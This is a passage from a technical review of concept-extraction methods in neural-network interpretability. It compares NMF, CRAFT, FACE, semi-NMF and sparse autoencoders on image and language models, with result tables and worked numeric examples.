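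### A compromise between PCA and k-means

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* compares the three methods without human judges, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. The results for ResNet50 include:

| Measure | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of zero coefficients (higher is sparser) | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
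| Instability across data subsets (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The researchers measured instability by extracting factors from different subsets of the images, pairing the most similar factors, and calculating how much their directions differed.

NMF comes second in every row, and the order is the same for the two other networks tested. PCA gives the closest reconstruction, while k-means gives the sparsest description and the most repeatable factors. But k-means cannot describe a crop as part ear and part grass, and PCA can miss a concept that is equally present in all images, such as a dog's head in photographs of dogs, because it adds nothing to the variance.

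NMF's reconstruction error is 0.03 higher than PCA's, but NMF produces many zeros and its factors are much more stable. That is a good trade-off for showing people a few concepts per image. The stability is also reassuring because NMF can have many equally good solutions, though an algorithm can return the same factors each time even if the network uses different ones.

### How CRAFT works

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) kept NMF but changed which activations it factorizes. They started with images the network assigned to a class, including misclassified ones, because they wanted to explain the network, not the labels. They then took random crops and resized them to the network's input size. Modern networks commonly see crops during training, whereas ACE fills the space around its irregular segments with a uniform value, which can distort the activations.

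CRAFT then averages each channel over all positions in the crop. This gives an activation matrix with one row per crop, which NMF decomposes into factors and coefficients. The crops with the highest coefficients for a factor show what it responds to. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the factors fixed and fits only the coefficients by non-negative least squares.

Fel and colleagues objected that ICE ties concepts to locations, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom become different concepts. This seems overstated, because ICE ignores position when it factorizes and would separate the two only if the network's activations for them differed.

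**Splitting a concept.** Late layers tend to merge the features of a class, so one factor there may mix several concepts. To separate them, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that factor, record their activations in an earlier layer, and run NMF again on those activations.

In a test of these sub-concepts, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people had to find the odd one out among five crops. The experts' accuracy was 70.2% with the original concepts and 74.8% with the sub-concepts, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The other group's accuracy was 61.1% with the original concepts and 67.0% with the sub-concepts (p = 0.043). In a second test, both groups chose the sub-concept as the better fit for a crop about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence, because a crop will usually look more like the other images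 in its group when the group is narrower.

**Scoring importance.** CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which come from the study of how variation in a model's inputs affects its output. Fel and colleagues multiply each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and record the class score Y. They repeat this many times. The total Sobol index of factor j is

Sⱼ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the jth)] / Var(Y)

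that is, the average share of the variance that would remain if one fixed every other multiplier. In the grid example, Y is 3.5 times the first multiplier minus 0.5 times the second, and the indices are 0.98 and 0.02. The index has no sign, so it hides the fact that the second factor counts against the class.

It captures interactions. If Y were the product of the two multipliers, neither factor would have any effect without the other, and each would have an index of 4/7. The indices would add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

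**Locating a concept.** ICE gets a heat map directly from its coefficients, but CRAFT can't because it averages over positions. CRAFT instead builds a heat map by calculating how a coefficient would change if each pixel changed. The coefficients are the solution of a minimisation problem and have no simple formula to differentiate, so CRAFT differentiates the equations that must hold at the minimum. This technique is called implicit differentiation.

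The observation (2,2,2) is the sum of the factors (2,1,0) and (0,1,2), so both coefficients are 1. Raising the first neuron's activation by 0.12 raises the first coefficient by 0.05, while raising the third neuron's activation by the same amount lowers it by 0.01. Combining these rates of change with the network's gradients shows how each pixel affects a coefficient. Heat-map methods such as Grad-CAM, which normally show which parts of an image affect a class score, can then show which parts affect a single concept.

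In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map marks the important region but does not explain the mistake. The two most influential CRAFT concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of shovels because people use shovels to clear snow.

### Does the network use these factors?

The usual test of an importance ranking is to remove factors from the reconstruction, the most important first, and measure how fast the class score or accuracy falls. Researchers also run the test in reverse, adding factors to an empty reconstruction. On more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues found that Sobol indices ranked the factors better than TCAV scores did. However, *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* proves that when the rest of the network is linear,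 ranking factors by coefficient times weight is optimal for both tests. ICE's contributions are these products, so Sobol indices should matter mainly in earlier layers.

A good ranking is of limited value if the factors as a whole do not preserve the network's decision. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with reconstructions. For the class "train", the network was still right on only 40% of the images with CRAFT's reconstruction. Their own method, FACE, therefore minimises

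½‖A − HW‖² + λ KL(p‖q)

where p and q are the network's class probabilities before and after the replacement, KL is a measure of how far q diverges from p, and λ sets how much the second term counts.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods again on 500 ImageNet classes. In the table, the first three result columns come from Bhusal and colleagues, who used ten classes, and the last two come from Akash and colleagues. A higher deletion score means accuracy falls faster when the top factors are removed.

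| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion, 10 classes | Deletion, 500 classes | Predictions kept, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.545 | 99.7% |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.808 | 97.6% |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.939 | 99.8% |

CRAFT's failure on trains was therefore far from typical. More strikingly, ICE has the lowest reconstruction error but the highest divergence and the worst deletion scores. This is compatible with the limit Kůr and colleagues proved, because its constant can be large. A small error in a direction the network is sensitive to can change the output more than a large error elsewhere.

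Akash and colleagues also compared plain NMF with a version that uses named concepts. A language model proposes 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears", and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, estimates where each phrase applies. The researchers use these scores as H and fit only W. This version had a deletion score of 0.902. When they let NMF learn H from the same activations, the network's predictions still survived in every case, but the deletion score dropped to 0.507. This is probably because plain NMF spreads the evidence for a class over many factors, so the network can still recognise the class without the top few.

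Optimising for the network's output may also make concepts harder to understand. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues did not test FACE with human participants and named this as a limitation.

### Predicting what the network will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) designed a test of whether explanations are useful. Participants study images together with the network's answers and explanations of those answers. They then predict the network's answers to new images, without explanations. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations did not help. Colin and colleagues tested only heat maps, with 30 people per condition. Fel and colleagues later used the same procedure for ACE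 and CRAFT.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heat-map method | 1.34 (Grad-CAM) | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who had seen CRAFT's explanations predicted the network's answers about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. Most of this gain remained when participants saw only the concepts. For the leaves, which are hard for non-experts to classify, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best heat maps.

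The fox task used images of red foxes and kit foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. People given CRAFT's explanations were right about 52% of the time, close to chance, while people given no explanations were right 60% of the time. No explanation method beat this baseline, so concepts did not help people understand the network's mistakes and may have misled them.

*CRAFT*'s lead over ACE may not be due to NMF, because CRAFT also uses different image regions, a different importance score and heat maps. To isolate NMF's effect, one would have to run CRAFT with k-means or PCA instead of NMF and repeat the test.

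*Sparks of Explainability* suggests that heat maps may fail in complex cases either because they show where the network looks but not what it detects there, or because the network's reasoning is too unlike a person's. The husky result supports the first explanation, and the fox result leaves the second possible. Better deletion scores may not solve the problem, since Colin and colleagues found that measures of a heat map's faithfulness to the network did not predict which methods would help people. Neither Bhusal and colleagues nor Akash and colleagues reported testing whether their newer factors help people.

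## Language models: NMF compared with sparse autoencoders

ICE and CRAFT could use plain NMF because the layers they factorized end in a ReLU. But most current language models are transformers, and many of their activations are negative.

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes neuron activations from the vector. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. Residual stream entries and MLP activations can both be negative, but how far below zero the MLP activations go depends on the model. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that never falls below about −0.17. Newer models usually multiply two numbers to get each activation, as Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) describe in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable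 as Sparse Autoencoders*. That product can be large and negative.

### Clipping and semi-NMF

The simplest fix is to replace every negative activation with zero. An early example is Ecco, a library for inspecting transformers. Its *NMF* code puts the MLP neurons of all layers side by side in one table (over 18,000 neurons even in the small model DistilGPT-2), sets negative activations to zero, and factorizes the table into 10 factors by default. According to a comment in the code, GELU allows only small negative values, so clipping loses little in GPT-2. Ecco also starts every run from the same random seed, so users get the same factors each time and cannot tell whether another seed would have changed them.

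Clipping negative activations to zero can do more damage in a newer model. Suppose three tokens have activations (2,−1,0), (0,1,2) and (2,0,2). The third is the sum of the first two, so two factors can reconstruct all three exactly. Clipping changes the first to (2,0,0). The third is then no longer the sum of the other two, and an exact factorization needs three factors.

Semi-NMF instead approximates A by HW with only the coefficients in H required to be zero or positive. The factors in W can have entries of either sign. Factors are still never subtracted, but a factor can now lower some neurons' activations while raising others', so two factors can partly cancel, as they do at the second neuron in this example.

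Allowing negative entries in the factors also makes the factorization less certain. The earlier table with rows (2,1,0), (0,1,2) and (2,2,2) has only one exact NMF with two factors, but semi-NMF allows others. For example, it can replace the factor (2,1,0) with (2, 0.5, −1) and rebuild the rows exactly, using coefficients (1, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 1.5). Choosing among these factorizations requires a further criterion, such as a preference for sparse factors.

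### More features than neurons

The second problem with language models is the number of things they represent. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them almost perpendicular directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses "feature" to mean a meaningful concept that the network represents as a direction.

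For example, two neurons can represent three features with the directions (1,0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, the direction of the activations shows which one it is. PCA can rebuild all these activations with two perpendicular directions, but at most one of them can match a feature. Semi-NMF needs three factors to rebuild them, because non-negative sums of two factors cover less than half of the plane.

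In general, NMF with k factors can separate at most k features. A few dozen may be enough for photographs of one class, but a broad sample of text covers thousands of subjects, and a factorization with 100 factors has to merge most of them or leave them out. Raising k alone does not fix plain NMF, because once k reaches the number of neurons, NMF can reconstruct the activations exactly by giving each neuron its own factor, without grouping any neurons.

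Sparse dictionary learning adds the missing requirement. It looks for a large dictionary of directions such that a weighted sum of only a few of them comes close to each activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary with a small neural network. Its encoder computes a coefficient for every direction, and its decoder adds the directions up:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

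Here x is the activation vector for one token, vᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, uᵢ holds the encoder's weights for that direction, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖vᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients and pushes most of them to zero. This term includes the length of vᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions. A common variant, the TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token and sets the rest to zero.

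An SAE has the same sign constraints as semi-NMF, though the methods differ in other ways. Its ReLU keeps the coefficients non-negative, while the entries of its directions can be positive or negative.

| | NMF | Semi-NMF | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | zero or positive | either sign | either sign |
| Source of sparsity | entries stop at zero | coefficients stop at zero; sparse factors need an extra rule | penalty or cap on the coefficients |
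| Usual number of factors | tens | hundreds | thousands to millions |
| Coefficients for a new input | solve a least-squares problem | solve a least-squares problem | run the encoder once |
| Usual data | images of one class | a few hundred sentences | a broad sample, often millions of tokens |
| Usual computation | whole table at once | whole table at once | small batches, at a cost that grows with factors × training steps |

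Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, but the remaining features numbered almost 12 million, far more than anyone has tried to extract with NMF.

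### Semi-NMF on MLP activations

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to MLP activations from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 so that each factor is a group of the model's own neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a factor does too, and researchers can examine both what activates the factor and what it contributes.

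With tokens as rows, the method minimises the squared error between A and HW by alternating two updates:

W ← (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀA

H ← H × √(([AWᵀ]₊ + H[WWᵀ]₋) / ([AWᵀ]₋ + H[WWᵀ]₊))

where [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and [X]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. The first update is ordinary least squares, which works because W has no sign constraint, plus a small constant λ for numerical stability. The second adapts Lee and Seung's multiplicative rule. It moves each negative term to the other side of the fraction, so the ratio can never be negative.

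For the factors (2,−1,0) and (0,1,2), the observation (2,0,2), and starting coefficients of (2,1), the update multiplies the first coefficient by √(5/10) and the second by √(6/5), giving about (1.41, 1.10). The squared error falls from 5 to 0.82, and further steps bring the coefficients towards (1,1).

During training, a winner-take-all step keeps the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values in each factor (5% for GPT-2, which has fewer neurons) and sets the rest to zero. This limits the number of neurons in each factor, whereas an SAE's penalty limits the number of factors active on each token.

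**Detecting concepts.** The researchers picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write 10 sentences about each. They factorized the activations for these 200 sentences into k factors, with k from 100 to 400. GPT-4o-mini then described each factor from the tokens with the highest coefficients, and wrote five new sentences that matched the description and five that did not.

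Each sentence's value is the highest cosine similarity between the factor and the activations of any token in the sentence. The detection score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the average value for fitting sentences and the average for the others. For instance, averages of 0.30 and 0.15 give a score of 0.69.

More than 75% of the factors scored above zero, though a factor unrelated to its description would do so about half the time. The scores generally matched or exceeded those of public SAEs, and they were higher than those of small SAEs that the researchers trained on the same sentences.

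**Steering.** The second test checked whether a factor affects what the model writes. The researchers gave the model the words "I think that" and amplified one factor while the model continued the text. They tried seven strengths in each direction, with eight continuations per setting, or 112 in all. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best setting, so text full of the concept but unreadable scores zero.

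Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that takes the average activations for 72 sentences with the concept and subtracts the average for 72 sentences without it. In early layers, steering often introduced the concept but made the text less fluent.

In a separate experiment on sentences about dates and times, the factors for the seven days of the week had many neurons in common. Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the weekdays. When the researchers repeatedly factorized the factors, using fewer each time, specific days merged into broader groups such as the weekend. Some merging is inevitable with fewer factors, but semi-NMF could have merged unrelated ones instead.

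They then amplified groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in each day's logit, the score from which the model calculates a token's probability. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. This experiment is the study's clearest evidence that the model uses these groups, because it tests specific predictions about the output and does not rely on a language model's ratings.

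### How fair the comparison is

Shafran and colleagues carefully trained their own SAEs as replacements for the public ones, but neither kind is directly comparable to semi-NMF. The public SAEs decompose the MLP's output rather than its neuron activations. They also have large dictionaries, with 16,000 to 32,000 features in the versions that Ye and colleagues tested. A random sample of 100 features will include rare and obscure ones, while all 100 semi-NMF factors come from a small set of sentences written to illustrate clear concepts.

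Training SAEs on the same sentences removes these differences but creates another problem. An SAE is designed to learn a large dictionary from a lot of data, and these had 100 features and were trained on 200 sentences. The researchers trained 252 of them and compared 2,520 checkpoints, but many still had features that never fired or fired too often. They thought further tuning could improve the results. The study therefore supports semi-NMF for small, focused datasets, but does not show that it would beat a large SAE at cataloguing what a model represents. In Gemma's layer 12, detection scores fell as k rose, and the researchers did not test more than 400 factors.

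Difference-in-means was also at a disadvantage. Its target concepts were descriptions of factors that the other methods had found, and it was trained on sentences that a language model wrote to fit those descriptions.

The study also does not compare its results with a simple baseline, individual neurons. Ye and colleagues scored these against SAEs on SAEBench, a set of standard tests. In one test, a classifier uses a few features to predict a property of the text. Its accuracy in Gemma 2 2B was 82.7% with neurons and 84.6% with SAE features, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was 87.6% and 87.9%. Even neurons from randomly initialised transformers gave 79.8% and 83.7%, so this test reveals little about what a model has learned. If single neurons do nearly as well as SAEs, beating SAEs does not prove that grouping neurons helps. The weekday experiment is better evidence for that, because shared and exclusive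 neurons had different effects.

### Later work

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), by two of the same researchers and a third, used semi-NMF to erase knowledge of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from Gemma and Llama. It tested the models with multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives 25%. After erasure with semi-NMF, Gemma still answered 43.7% correctly and Llama 43.8%. With CRISP, which uses SAE features, the figures were 32.9% and 36.9%, and both models kept more of their general knowledge. The gap may not come from the features, because CRISP also fine-tunes the model, while the semi-NMF method removes directions from its weights.

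Suslik and colleagues got better results by also editing the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Adding this step to semi-NMF reduced accuracy to 37.7% on Gemma and 29.1% on Llama. After retraining on text about the erased concept, Llama recovered to only 35%, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods. To find the directions to remove from the embeddings, the researchers used a factorization that has no sign constraint and relies on sparsity instead, keeping 1% of each factor's coefficients.

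Other methods differ more from NMF. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) decomposes each neuron's weights without using activations, so its results do not depend on the researcher's choice of sentences. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) groups activations into regions, each with its own local directions. It reports an average interpretability score of 0.96, against 0.29 for SAEs, but the two scores are based on different criteria. Graduate students judged whether the new method's features formed coherent clusters, whereas an SAE feature counted as interpretable if its description fitted the context.

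### Stability and reconstruction

The earlier comparison of PCA, NMF and k-means found a trade-off between close reconstruction and repeatable factors. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off when comparing semi-NMF with SAEs on image models, though the figures may not carry over to language. For DINOv2, they trained each method with 2,000 factors, more than the model's 768 activations per image position, and set 90% of the coefficients to zero.

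Stability is the average cosine similarity between each factor from one training run and its best match in another run with a different random seed. A stability of 1 means that the runs found the same directions.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 141.6 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 5.4 |
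| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 5.9 |

Convex NMF builds its factors from weighted combinations of the observations. Fel and colleagues used the same idea in the relaxed archetypal SAE, where each direction must lie close to a weighted average of real activations. Their results show that an SAE can be as stable as the factorizations while reconstructing almost as well as the TopK SAE.

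A stability of 0.54 is poor for a method meant to reveal what a network represents. It could mean that about half of the directions recur and the rest are new, as Fel and colleagues assume as a first approximation, or that most directions shift considerably. Semi-NMF's stable rank, which estimates how many dimensions the factors mainly occupy, is only about 5. Fel and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of structure, but factors that point in similar directions are also easier to match between runs, so the high stability scores need some caution too.

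In another test, they made collages of four known objects and checked whether some factor could signal the presence of each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 83.0% for semi-NMF, 81.4% for the TopK SAE, 80.9% for ICA, 76.8% for k-means and 94.8% for the archetypal SAE. Each dataset had 9 to 20 kinds of object, so always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time. The older methods therefore recovered the objects only partially.

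### When a method can recover the true concepts

Even stable factors may not be the true concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) assume that unknown concepts generate the activations and look for conditions under which the activations determine those concepts, apart from their order and perhaps their scale.

Suppose sparse dictionary learning represents each activation vector as a weighted sum of at most s directions. The dictionary is unique if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The three directions in the plane meet this condition when one feature is active at a time, because any two are independent, but not when two can be active together, because four directions in a plane cannot be independent.

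Ordinary SAEs do not enforce this condition, so they lack the guarantee. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking whether a trained dictionary meets the condition, but a full check would be impractical for the largest dictionaries. With 300 features active at once, it would have to cover every set of 600 directions among millions. The theorem also assumes that the model of the data is exactly right and that the full distribution of activations is known.

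ICA is guaranteed to recover the concepts if they combine linearly, are statistically independent, and include at most one with a Gaussian distribution. But standard ICA assumes there are no more concepts than neurons, which rules out superposition. Concepts in text also often occur together, so they aren't independent.

The evidence on ICA in language models is thin and mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Shafran and Geva, cites early work by Cunningham and colleagues that found ICA no more interpretable than SAEs. It also cites a 2026 study by Liu and Han in which ICA performed about as well as SAEs. Liu and Han attribute the earlier results to implementations that did not suit the scale and statistics of neural activations. The survey leaves open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or an underestimated method.

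Barez and colleagues list readable parts and uniqueness guarantees as strengths of NMF, and limited sparsity and the need for non-negative data as weaknesses. They recommend it for naturally non-negative data and note that large dictionaries require a lot of computation. They also state that classical NMF does not suit neural network activations, which is true for most current language models but not for ReLU layers. They consider semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but note that there are still few systematic large-scale comparisons.
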